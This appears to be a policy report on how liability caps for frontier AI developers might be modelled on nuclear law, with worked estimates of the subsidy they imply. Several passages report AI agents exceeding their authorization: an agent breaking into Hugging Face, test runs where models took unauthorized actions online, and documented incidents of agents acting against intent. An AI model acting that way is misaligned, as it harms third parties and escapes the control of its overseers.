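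The value placed on deaths and land matters most when the loss is close to the cap. Taxpayers for Common Sense cites an analysis in which a fire in a spent-fuel pool causes up to $599 billion of property damage and 143,000 cancer deaths. At $5 million each, the deaths add $715 billion, roughly doubling the subsidy. In the much smaller accident that the Atomic Energy Commission considered, property damage is $17 billion, only $1 billion above a $16 billion cap. Adding $23.5 billion for deaths and injuries makes the uncovered loss more than 20 times as large.

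The cap also affects the subsidy only when losses are near it. In Horst's version with a $10 billion worst case, raising the cap in 1988 cut the subsidy by a factor of 11. If the worst case is $100 billion or more, a cap of $560 million and a cap of $16 billion give similar subsidies.

The risk load is the hardest cause to rank, because nobody has offered this cover, so it has no market price. Koplow found some evidence that insurers could provide more cover. Constellation Energy, the company behind the Calvert Cliffs plan, carried about $6.5 billion of insurance for damage to its own plant and lost output, 14 times what it would have had to provide for harm to the public. He suspected that price, not a shortage of insurers, kept the public's cover low. However, $3.2 billion of that insurance applied only to certain terrorist attacks and was shared among several sites. Damage to a plant is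 also limited to the plant's value, so an insurer can price it much more easily than damage to a region. Even the full $6.5 billion is less than 8 percent of the $84 billion that a $100 billion accident would leave uncovered.

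## Proposals to cap the liability of frontier AI developers

Some researchers want lawmakers to adapt the nuclear arrangement for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Like a reactor, such a model could cause a rare accident that costs far more than its developer could pay. Several American bills would also protect AI developers from lawsuits, but they work quite differently from the nuclear cap.

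Suppose an AI accident does $100 billion of damage, the developer can pay for all of it, and victims have an 80 percent chance of winning in court. Their expected compensation is $80 billion. A liability cap of $16 billion would cut this to $12.8 billion, and immunity would cut it to zero. If a law instead changed what counts as proof, so that the chance of winning fell to 60 percent, expected compensation would be $60 billion, but a court could still award the full $100 billion.

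Only the cap sets a sum, C, that can be used in the formula for reactors. Immunity is equivalent to setting C at zero for the harm it covers, and a change in the rules of proof provides no value for C.

### Trout's nuclear-style regime

The proposal closest to the Price-Anderson Act is in Trout (2024), *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. It would apply only to "critical AI occurrences", events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. A law might define them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as critical infrastructure).

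After such an event, the developer would have to pay victims even if it had not been careless. It would lose most of its legal defenses, though it could still argue that a victim had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it. Nobody else would be liable, so a bank that used the model would owe other victims nothing. The developer's liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance.

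Trout would put all the liability on developers because they can usually prevent harm most cheaply. A company that only uses a model can do less to prevent harm as the model becomes more autonomous, or when the developer knows much more about the model.

He supports a cap mainly to make the risk insurable, because he expects premiums for unlimited cover to be prohibitive. As Rothwell does for small reactor owners, he also argues that a cap need not cost victims anything, provided it is well above the developer's expected assets and insurance is compulsory.

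This argument works for a start-up but not for Google, whose parent company is worth trillions of dollars. Insurers could not cover a cap above that value, and a lower cap would reduce the amount victims could collect.

Trout also expects that a cap much above about $200 billion would lead developers to build less but not to spend more on safety. He offers the figure as an example, not as a recommended cap, and gives no evidence for it.

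A cap at that level could still affect how much care developers take. Suppose a safety measure would cut the yearly chance of a $500 billion accident from one in 100,000 to one in 200,000. It would save society $2.5 million a year on average, but a developer with a $200 billion cap would save only $1 million. If the measure cost $2 million a year, the developer would not buy it. Trout's claim holds only if developers would already have bought every worthwhile measure before their liability reached $200 billion.

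Building less might also be the right response to a serious risk. Trout counters that frontier AI may benefit people who do not pay for it, and that this justifies keeping premiums affordable. But this is an argument for a subsidy, and a cap makes accident victims pay for it unless the government compensates them.

### Compulsory insurance and the size of the pool

Trout wants insurance to be compulsory partly because developers are to some extent judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay all the damages they might owe. He also worries about a winner's curse, in which the most successful developers are those that underestimated the risk most. Compulsory insurance would make a company pay a premium every year for a remote loss, even if it thinks the loss will never happen.

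Trout also expects insurers to act somewhat like regulators. They would have few past claims to learn from, so they would have to model how accidents could happen and monitor developers closely. They would probably pool their money, and they would have more reason to fund safety research because no competitors could copy their work. Trout points to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American reactor operators inspect one another's plants. When a utility ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, which led to the dismissal of the chief executive and chief operating officer.

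However, insurers may offer AI developers little cover, judging by the nuclear precedent. A $200 billion cap would be 400 times the $500 million that insurers provide for each reactor site. Reactor owners fund most of their cap through a pool covering 95 reactors, but there are far fewer frontier developers. If ten of them split a $200 billion bill equally, each would owe $20 billion, about 120 times the most an owner can owe for one reactor.

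### Weil's case for punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants to raise developers' liability, not limit it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that ordinary damages discourage only the harm that a court can make a company pay for. A developer would not pay the full cost of an accident that bankrupted it or left no court to hear the case, so it has too little financial reason to prevent the worst accidents.

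Weil proposes that when a failure does modest harm but could have been catastrophic, courts add punitive damages to the compensation, in proportion to the uninsurable risk the developer took. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement.

Suppose a type of failure usually does $100 million of damage but does $5 trillion one time in 1,000. Each failure then costs society $5.1 billion on average. To make the developer bear that cost, a court would add about $5 billion to the $100 million the developer owes after an ordinary failure. The table (in billions of dollars) compares this approach with a fully insured $200 billion cap.

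| | Ordinary failure | Catastrophe | Average per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | 0.1 | 5,000 | 5.1 |
| Developer's payment with a $200 billion cap | 0.1 | 200 | 0.3 |
| Developer's payment under Weil's rule, if it pays nothing after a catastrophe | 5.1 | 0 | 5.1 |

Weil's rule gives the developer the right incentive in this example only if the court knows that one failure in 1,000 is catastrophic. If the true figure is one in 10,000, the punitive damages should be $0.5 billion, and the court would have charged ten times the correct amount. Economists have been unable to determine the same kind of probability for reactors. The rule also does nothing about a catastrophe that happens before any smaller accident. And the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, while those in the example are 50 times the compensation.

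An incident of roughly the kind Weil has in mind has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has yet done more than $1 billion of damage or killed large numbers of people. Under Weil's rule, a court would also have to ask how much worse the breach could have been.

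For losses that no insurer could cover, Trout would rely on government reinsurance or indemnity, as the United States does for terrorism insurance. Taxpayers would then bear the risk of those losses, whereas Weil wants developers to pay for it in advance.

### Later papers that draw on nuclear law

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out that the nuclear cap limits compensation but not the harm an accident can do. They still think a cap could be a useful reward for AI developers that a federal body certifies as documenting their safety practices well. In their view, the Price-Anderson Act shows that a cap can encourage companies to adopt strict standards voluntarily. The nuclear evidence for this is weak, because reactor owners must meet federal safety rules to get a license whether or not they want the cap.

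Kierans and colleagues also want developers to stay responsible when other people misuse their models. They note that a reactor operator is liable for harm that third parties cause if its security was inadequate.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) examines strict liability, pooled funds and layered insurance as possible models but proposes no specific cap. Tran doubts that governments should pay for losses above what private insurers cover. Vaccines and nuclear power arguably provide public benefits, but private companies mostly develop AI for profit, so public cover could let them keep the gains while taxpayers bear the losses. The case for public cover is stronger where a government is closely involved in developing or using a system.

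Tran is also skeptical of making one party liable for everything. A reactor has one operator, usually a large company, but a small firm in Southeast Asia might modify a freely available American model to build a medical chatbot. If a system built this way caused a catastrophe, Trout's rule would send every claim to the American developer, even if the local changes were to blame. If the small firm were liable instead, it could not pay the victims. When European governments drafted the Paris Convention, Germany and Austria objected that making only the operator liable would let other negligent parties escape responsibility.

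### Immunity in Illinois for the largest harms

The Illinois General Assembly's bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would exempt frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report. It could also qualify by agreeing to the European Union's safety requirements, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing, provided that it had a similar protocol.

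A critical harm is one that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, or causes at least $1 billion of property damage. It must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

Under these thresholds, a developer that was careless but not reckless could owe $900 million for an accident that caused $900 million of property damage, but nothing for one that caused $2 billion. With a $1 billion cap, it would owe $1 billion for the larger accident. The Hugging Face breach would probably be too small to qualify for immunity.

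Camryn Cutinello's report on the committee hearing described SB 3444 as an OpenAI initiative. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, the last action listed by BillTrack50 (2026) as of July. The bill will lapse when the current legislature ends in January 2027 unless lawmakers pass it first.

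Illinois passed a different bill, SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6 (WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026)). It requires large developers to hire outside auditors and lets the state attorney general seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. That limit applies to fines, not damages, and the law gives victims no new right to sue.

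### The RISE Act and California's SB 813

The federal RISE Act (U.S. Congress, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, 2025), introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis in June 2025, would also give AI developers immunity, but for errors their products make while licensed professionals are using them to serve clients. A developer would have to publish how it built and tested the product and what instructions govern its behavior, and warn professionals about known weaknesses. It could lose the immunity if it failed to update these documents within 30 days of finding a serious new flaw, and it would have none for reckless or willful misconduct.

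*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) says that the bill does not grant "blanket immunity" because doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals remain responsible for their advice. However, if an engineer relied on an AI system to check a dam and the dam failed, the developer would owe nothing. Victims could recover only from the engineer, who would have far fewer assets than the developer.

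The RISE Act had no co-sponsors as of April 2026 (AIP, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, 2025) and was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June (PolicySoup, *RISE Act of 2025*, 2025). It too lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given a developer civil immunity for harm from any AI model certified by a private organization that the attorney general had approved, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The legislature removed the immunity before the governor signed the bill on September 9, 2026.

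The signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set up a system by 2028 for approving auditors. Developers do not have to use an approved auditor. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is formally a rule about evidence and does not change the standard of proof a victim must meet.

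Similarly, under American negligence law, following industry practice can help a defendant but does not settle the case. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner was held negligent for not having a working radio receiver, although most tugboats did not have one. A clean audit might have the same effect for a developer. Some European reforms and proposals would instead help victims. Tran describes presumptions that make developers show their system was not at fault, because victims can rarely find out how it works.

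The table compares these measures with the nuclear arrangement.

| Measure | Type of limit | Who pays victims | Compulsory insurance | What victims gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | Cap of about $16 billion | Site's insurers, then all reactor owners | Yes | A shared fund, and operators give up most defenses after a major release |
| Trout's proposal | Cap, with no fixed sum | Developer and its insurers | Yes | No need to prove fault |
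| Illinois SB 3444 | Conditional immunity for the largest harms | Developer only if reckless or worse | No | Published safety plans |
| RISE Act | Conditional immunity for errors in professional use | The professional | No | Published information about the product |
| California SB 813, as signed | None; rule about evidence | Whoever the court finds liable | No | Possibly an independent audit |

Reactor owners have to finance a compensation fund in exchange for their liability cap. Under the two immunity bills, AI developers would have to publish information, including safety plans, but would not have to pay into a fund. The plans might prevent some accidents, but they would not provide money for victims.

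### Federal bills at the end of 2026

Most recent federal proposals would add duties or make lawsuits easier. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported in October 2026 on a House Democrat's draft bill that would help people sue developers over harm from AI. Two other bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That survey lists no bill that would cap damages, but it does not cover every proposal.

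Several federal proposals contain large dollar figures that are not caps on what a developer would owe victims. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government ask a judge to block a model that poses a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order.

People usually sue for accidental harm under state law, so a federal bill that blocked those claims without creating a federal right to sue would in effect give developers immunity, even if it never used the word. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new risk disclosure, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Broadband Breakfast mentions no limit on damages in the Act. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, has since proposed letting states keep stricter rules.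 In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would combine a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Its effect on victims would depend on whether the override covered ordinary negligence claims and whether victims could sue under the new federal duty.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, while the White House stays Republican. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has published a plan for the new Congress that includes AI liability rules.

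## What a cap on frontier AI liability would be worth

Nobody appears to have published a yearly value for a cap on what AI developers would owe after a disaster. The nuclear estimates came from insurance premiums, engineering studies and past accidents, and the AI industry has very little usable data of these kinds. For now, anyone valuing a cap has to assume an accident and work out its consequences.

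The closest published calculation is a blog post, *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker 2026). It values the limit that bankruptcy puts on a company's losses, not a legal cap. Baker imagines an AI company worth $800 billion and an event with a one-in-10,000 chance of doing $5 trillion of damage, which is an expected loss of $500 million. Much of the company's value is goodwill, so he assumes that a loss of $400 billion would bankrupt it. The company's own expected loss is then $40 million, and other people bear the remaining $460 million.

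Baker also estimates how much the company would spend on safety. His figures fit a rule in which every $20 million of spending cuts the risk tenfold. If the company starts with an expected loss of R and spends s, both in millions of dollars, its total cost is

s + R × 10^(−s/20)

The cheapest choice for a company with $40 million at stake is to spend $13.3 million, while a company that faced the whole $500 million would spend $35.2 million. At the lower level of spending, the expected damage to society is about $109 million. (Baker gives $122 million, which apparently includes the company's spending.)

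Adding a $16 billion legal cap to this model cuts the company's expected payment to $1.6 million. The first dollar spent on safety would then save the company only 18 cents, so it spends nothing. The company gains about $20 million, but the expected damage to society rises by $391 million, back to $500 million. None of the nuclear estimates counts this kind of change in behavior. The model probably exaggerates this change, because a company would lose most of its value after a $5 trillion disaster even with a cap, and would still want to prevent one.

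### What AI insurance covers in 2026

OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the think tank CSIS. The report was sponsored by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI. Specialist insurers sell smaller policies, mostly to companies that use AI or build products on it. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. Munich Re sells a policy that pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level.

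Ordinary insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their coverage. Standard exclusion clauses for generative AI became available in January 2026. More than 60 insurers have applied to use such clauses, and state regulators have reportedly approved over 80 percent of the requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to refuse any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. In July the body that drafts standard clauses confirmed that it was working on exclusions for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Insurers do not have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worry is exaggerated, since existing policies already pay some AI claims.

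Until the exclusions take effect, most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in general policies that neither mention nor price the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at more than 90 percent. (Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit if companies bought separate AI cover.) The premiums on these policies therefore don't show what insurers believe about AI accidents.

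Insurance for catastrophes is even scarcer. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. The premium method therefore fails at its first step. A reactor's premium has to allow for catastrophes, but an AI insurer's premium doesn't have to allow for those its policy excludes.

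Even a policy without exclusions would give only a very loose upper bound on the subsidy. Suppose OpenAI paid a premium of 3 percent of its $300 million coverage limit, or $9 million a year. That rate is the top of the range that Trout assumes for American property and casualty insurance in general, and the real price may be quite different. If insurers expected to pay out the whole premium in claims, they could expect losses above $300 million at most once in about 33 years. If each of those losses were $500 billion, the expected loss above a $16 billion cap would be $14.5 billion a year.

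OpenAI and Anthropic have also reportedly considered setting up captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent company. The parent would be paying premiums to its own subsidiary, so the premiums would be no better evidence of what outsiders think the risk is.

### Risk models without yearly probabilities

There seems to be no engineering model that gives the yearly chance of AI losses of different sizes. Trout and colleagues list catastrophe models among the tools that insurers and modeling firms still have to build. They describe one scenario in which a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage sets off an economic slowdown and costs the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. The scenario gives the size of a loss but not its probability.

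Test results are the closest thing in AI to the component failure rates in a reactor study. CSIS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found models from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Allowing for sampling error alone, the underlying rate could be between about 5 and 14 percent, a fairly narrow range by the standards of reactor safety.

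Estimating the chance of a $500 billion accident from that rate requires at least three more numbers: how many comparable runs happen in a year, how often an unauthorized action reaches something vital, and how often nobody stops it in time. If each is uncertain by a factor of ten, their product is uncertain by a factor of up to 1,000. The rate in ordinary use may also differ from the rate in tests.

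Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use scores from such tests to set prices. This could work well for frequent small failures, such as wrong refunds or deleted files, because insurers would soon learn from claims whether their prices were right. For catastrophes, common-cause failures would be a bigger problem than they were in the reactor studies, because three companies supply more than 80 percent of the models that businesses use, and three cloud providers supply about 60 percent of the computing services that agents run on. Trout and colleagues think it is too early to speculate about how frequent or severe accidents involving many interacting agents would be.

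### Incidents with no recorded cost

The 2026 incidents do not provide the missing loss data. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to help defend the wider community. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the dispute, and the request does not measure the damage. According to CSIS, none of the summer's break-ins by AI agents did substantial real-world harm. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* reports that the research group METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers acted against what people intended, but this count does not show what the incidents cost.

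A few older cases do have dollar figures. CSIS lists the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada lost over its chatbot's false statements, a $25 million fraud at the engineering firm Arup that used AI-generated video of its executives, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. These cases have too little in common to form one distribution. In the Arup case a criminal used AI as a tool, and the settlement arose from Anthropic's decisions about copyrighted material, not from an accident.

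The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If five frontier developers have each operated for four years without one, the industry has 20 catastrophe-free developer-years. Under the statistical method used above for reactors, that record is consistent with a rate of up to 18 percent a year for each developer. At $500 billion per accident, each developer's expected loss above a $16 billion cap could then be anywhere from zero to $89 billion a year. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 a year would take about 3,700 developer-years without a catastrophe, and the early years would be poor evidence about later, more capable models.

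A survey like the Swiss one would not need an accident record, but nobody seems to have asked possible victims what they would pay for more cover. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, surveyed 600 people who buy insurance for companies, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for a policy that explicitly covered generative AI. They were valuing protection for their own companies, so their answers don't measure what the public would pay.

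### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are assumptions, not estimates of the risk. One developer has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion accident for which it would be legally responsible, so the expected loss is $500 million a year. A $16 billion cap, about the same as the limit for an American reactor, would leave $484 billion of the damage uncovered, or an expected $484 million a year.

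That value assumes the developer could pay the whole $500 billion. If victims could collect only $100 billion from it, the cap would save it $84 billion per accident, or $84 million a year on average. The other $400 billion would go uncompensated with or without the cap, because the developer would not have the money.

The table varies the chance of the accident and compares the results with revenue of $65 billion. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed that figure by the end of July. The developer can pay $100 billion, as before.

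| Yearly chance of the accident | Expected uncovered loss | Share of revenue | Value of the cap to the developer | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $48 million | 0.07% | $8.4 million | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $484 million | 0.7% | $84 million | 0.13% |
| 1 in 100 | $4.8 billion | 7.4% | $840 million | 1.3% |

The $840,000 subsidy in the reactor example is about 0.3 percent of the $300 million in revenue that a large plant earned in 2002. In the middle row, the uncovered loss is more than 0.3 percent of revenue, and the developer's gain is less. The bottom row describes a very dangerous industry. If five developers each had a one-in-100 annual chance of a $500 billion accident, one would happen about every 20 years.

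The cap saves this developer as much in a $100 billion accident as in a $500 billion one, because the developer can't pay more than $100 billion in either case. If there were also a one-in-100 chance each year of a $100 billion accident, the cap would be worth another $840 million a year to the developer. Estimating a cap's value to a company therefore requires knowing how often losses fall between the cap and the company's assets. The very largest losses mainly affect how much the public bears.

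A cap of $200 billion, Trout's example, is worth nothing to this developer, because bankruptcy already limits its liability to $100 billion. If the law also required it to insure the full $200 billion, the fair premium would be $200 million a year, twice the $100 million it would expect to pay without insurance. The extra $100 million would go to victims. If investors wanted 0.1 percent of the $200 billion a year for backing the policy, that would add another $200 million. The total would be $400 million a year, or 0.6 percent of the revenue in the table.

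Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. To reach $200 billion, the other $180 billion would have to come from a fund shared by developers or from the government. A developer might just be able to buy a $16 billion policy. At the same prices it would cost $32 million a year, and the developer would still be $68 million better off than without the cap.

### What a developer could pay after a disaster

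The $100 billion in the example could easily be far too high or too low, because AI companies' values change quickly and much of what they own is hard to sell. In 2025, Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion. Less than a year later, the commentator Dean Ball, whom Baker quotes, put it at $800 billion. The next table uses the one-in-1,000 chance and the $16 billion cap.

| Most that victims could collect | Value of the cap to the developer | Expected loss uncompensated without the cap | Expected loss uncompensated with the cap |
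|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $4 million | $480 million | $484 million |
| $100 billion | $84 million | $400 million | $484 million |
| $400 billion | $384 million | $100 million | $484 million |
| $500 billion or more | $484 million | $0 | $484 million |

For a young company, the top row may be more accurate than the company's market value suggests. Trout points out that AI start-ups' assets are mostly algorithms, reputation and skilled staff. Staff can leave for a competitor, since California does not enforce non-compete agreements, and software loses much of its value when its owner fails. A disaster could also scare off investors who might otherwise have paid the damages. Trout thinks that even a $20 billion bill could bankrupt most of the start-ups, though he considers Anthropic a possible exception and is unsure about OpenAI.

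Companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon belong near the bottom of the table. Each has hundreds of billions of dollars of net assets and large revenues from other businesses. The same cap could therefore be worth around 100 times as much to one of them as to a start-up with an equally dangerous model, which makes it a poor way to help new firms compete.

### One incident or ten thousand

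Unlike a reactor accident, which happens at one known place, a faulty AI model can do damage at thousands of companies at once, so the value of a cap depends on how the law counts incidents. Suppose a flaw in one model costs each of 10,000 companies $50 million, for a total of $500 billion. If the law treats this as one incident, a $16 billion cap leaves $484 billion uncovered. If it treats each company's loss as a separate incident, the cap is worth nothing because every loss is far below it.

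A bill could settle the question in advance, but the wording is hard to get right. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. They settled in January 2024, a day before the case was due to reach New Jersey's highest court, according to CSIS.

Losses that happen together also make cover more expensive. If five AI developers could share $484 billion of collateral at 0.1 percent a year, as the reactors did in the earlier example, each would pay about $97 million. But if one weakness common to all their models could cause five such accidents in the same year, each would need its own collateral and pay $484 million. Trout and colleagues see some protection against common failures because developers maintain several families of models with different weaknesses, many businesses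 keep a second supplier ready, and frequent updates remove old flaws before they can spread.

Much of the cost of a widespread failure might never become a legal claim. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the attacks of September 11, 2001 caused about $150 billion in losses and lost output, of which deaths and property damage made up $56 billion. If courts awarded the same share of the losses from a $500 billion AI disaster, victims could claim about $187 billion. Counting only those claims, rather than the full loss, would lower the expected loss above the cap from $484 million to $171 million a year.

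### Risk that changes with each model

A reactor keeps much the same design for 40 years or more. AI changes faster. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, so past claims soon become a poor guide to future losses. A new model can also change the risk even if it has no flaw. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in widely used software, which changed what a cyberattack might cost companies that had never used the model. Anthropic restricted access to it, which also kept insurers from assessing it themselves.

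The value of a multi-year cap depends heavily on this trend. If the yearly chance stays at one in 10,000, the expected uncovered loss over ten years is $484 million. If it starts there and doubles every year, the total is about $50 billion, and the chance reaches 5 percent in the tenth year. If it halves every year, the total is under $100 million. The evidence is mixed, since tests of accuracy and harmlessness show steady gains while the worst incidents seem to be getting worse.

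Copying the nuclear arrangement would make the problem harder, because a reactor keeps its protection for life. Legislators writing an AI law would have to specify whether a cap adopted for today's models also covers a much more capable model released under the same name five years later.

### Harm done through users, and proof of fault

Many of the AI disasters that people fear begin with a user who wants to do harm. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over such misuse if they join a private oversight scheme. The protection would not cover harm that a developer did with its own model, or duties set by statute, such as those in consumer protection law.

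A shield of this kind can be worth nearly as much as a cap. In the main example, if misuse accounts for 60 percent of the chance of the accident, the shield would save the developer $60 million a year, compared with $84 million for the $16 billion cap. Both together would save it about $94 million.

Developers have already limited what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers use similar terms, with an exception for copyright and similar claims. These contracts don't bind third parties, so a person injured in an attack planned with a model could still sue. But if a hospital pays its patients for harm done by a faulty model, it may recover only a year of fees from the developer. When most of the loss falls on customers in this way, a legal cap adds little to the protection developers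 already have by contract.

Having to prove fault reduces the value of a cap further. Unlike the victims of a severe reactor accident, someone suing an AI developer for negligence has to show that it was careless, and courts have not yet settled what counts as careful development. If victims had a 30 percent chance of winning, the developer's expected payment without a cap would be $30 million a year instead of $100 million, and the cap would be worth about $25 million.

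Trout would combine a cap with liability that does not depend on fault. For a developer that can pay A, with victims who would otherwise win with probability q, the net gain from that bargain for each accident is

q × A − C

With A at $100 billion and C at $16 billion, the developer gains only if victims would have won more than 16 percent of the time. At 30 percent it gains $14 million a year, and at 10 percent it loses $6 million. A cap that looks like a large subsidy when liability is certain can therefore be a net cost to the industry, and a gain to victims, if the cases would be hard to win.

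### Harms too large to compensate

COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion of direct, health-related damage in the United States alone, according to Trout and colleagues. If an AI-assisted pandemic had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing the same loss, the expected uncovered loss would be about $10 billion a year. The cap would be worth only $84 million a year to a developer with $100 billion to pay claims.

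Some AI researchers also fear accidents that could kill everyone. The subsidy formula doesn't work for that case, since nobody would be left to compensate. An analyst could multiply the number of deaths by a value per life, but the result would measure how much a developer should spend on prevention, not a transfer between a company and its victims. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but they think insuring smaller disasters with similar causes may still help, because an insurer that had to pay for those would want developers to prevent them.

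### Data that would narrow the range

The chance of an accident has the largest effect in the first table, where the lowest and highest values differ by a factor of 100. Incident reports would help, provided they include costs and near misses. CSIS wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to run an anonymous, voluntary database, with mandatory reporting of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. Illinois already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Trout and colleagues propose recording the model involved, the type of harm, the cause and the estimated loss. They doubt that companies will voluntarily report near misses that could hurt their reputation, and cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information.

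Turning a count of incidents into a rate also requires a measure of usage. Reactor analysts divide by reactor-years, and an AI analyst might divide by the hours that agents run or the tasks they complete. Trout and colleagues have built an initial index of incidents relative to usage, but it relies on public reports, which are incomplete.

Better incident data would soon improve the price of ordinary cover. It would do less for catastrophes, where nuclear analysts still disagree after thousands of reactor-years. Three other facts would be easier to establish and would each change the value of a cap considerably:

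- what developers could pay after a disaster, including any insurance and the money in their captives;
- how often victims win, which will become clearer as courts decide the first negligence cases;
- what the bill counts as a single incident.

The price of a real policy that covered catastrophes, even a small one, would be useful too.

### Stating the subsidy in a bill

When the US government guarantees a loan, its budget records at the start the present value of the default payments it expects to make, minus the fees it expects to collect. A bill that capped AI liability could include a similar estimate, but ordinary budget rules would not produce one. A cap shifts losses to victims, not the Treasury, so its direct budget cost could be zero even if the public lost an average of $484 million a year. Congress would have to request a separate estimate of victims' losses.

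With the $16 billion cap from the main example, a chance that stays constant for ten years, and a 3 percent interest rate, the estimate for one developer would look like this.

| Yearly chance of the accident | Ten-year loss to the public | Ten-year gain to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.4 billion | $0.07 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $4.1 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $41 billion | $7.2 billion |

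A single figure from the middle row would be misleading, as past use of the Congressional Budget Office's $600,000 estimate shows. A bill could instead publish the whole table with its assumptions, and the estimate could then change as evidence came in. An agency that guarantees thousands of loans can check its estimates against each year's defaults, but an estimate for AI catastrophes might go untested for decades.

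A government promise to pay for losses above the cap would be easier to include in the budget. CSIS recommends preparing one, with federal money above the industry's own, but not putting it into effect until there are enough data to set its terms. It describes a sketch by Trout and colleagues in which private insurance covers about the first $500 million and an industry-financed fund adds an amount in the low tens of billions. CSIS calls this the Price-Anderson model, although for large reactors the American law commits Congress only to considering further relief.

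If the private layers came to $20 billion, the government would owe $480 billion after the accident in the example, an expected cost of $480 million a year. Trout has suggested that the government charge developers a premium based on their risk and spend the money on safety. An annual premium of $480 million would remove the expected subsidy, and a premium of $100 million would reduce it to $380 million. The government would have to choose the accident probability itself to set the premium, and an error by a factor of ten would make the premium ten times too high or too low.
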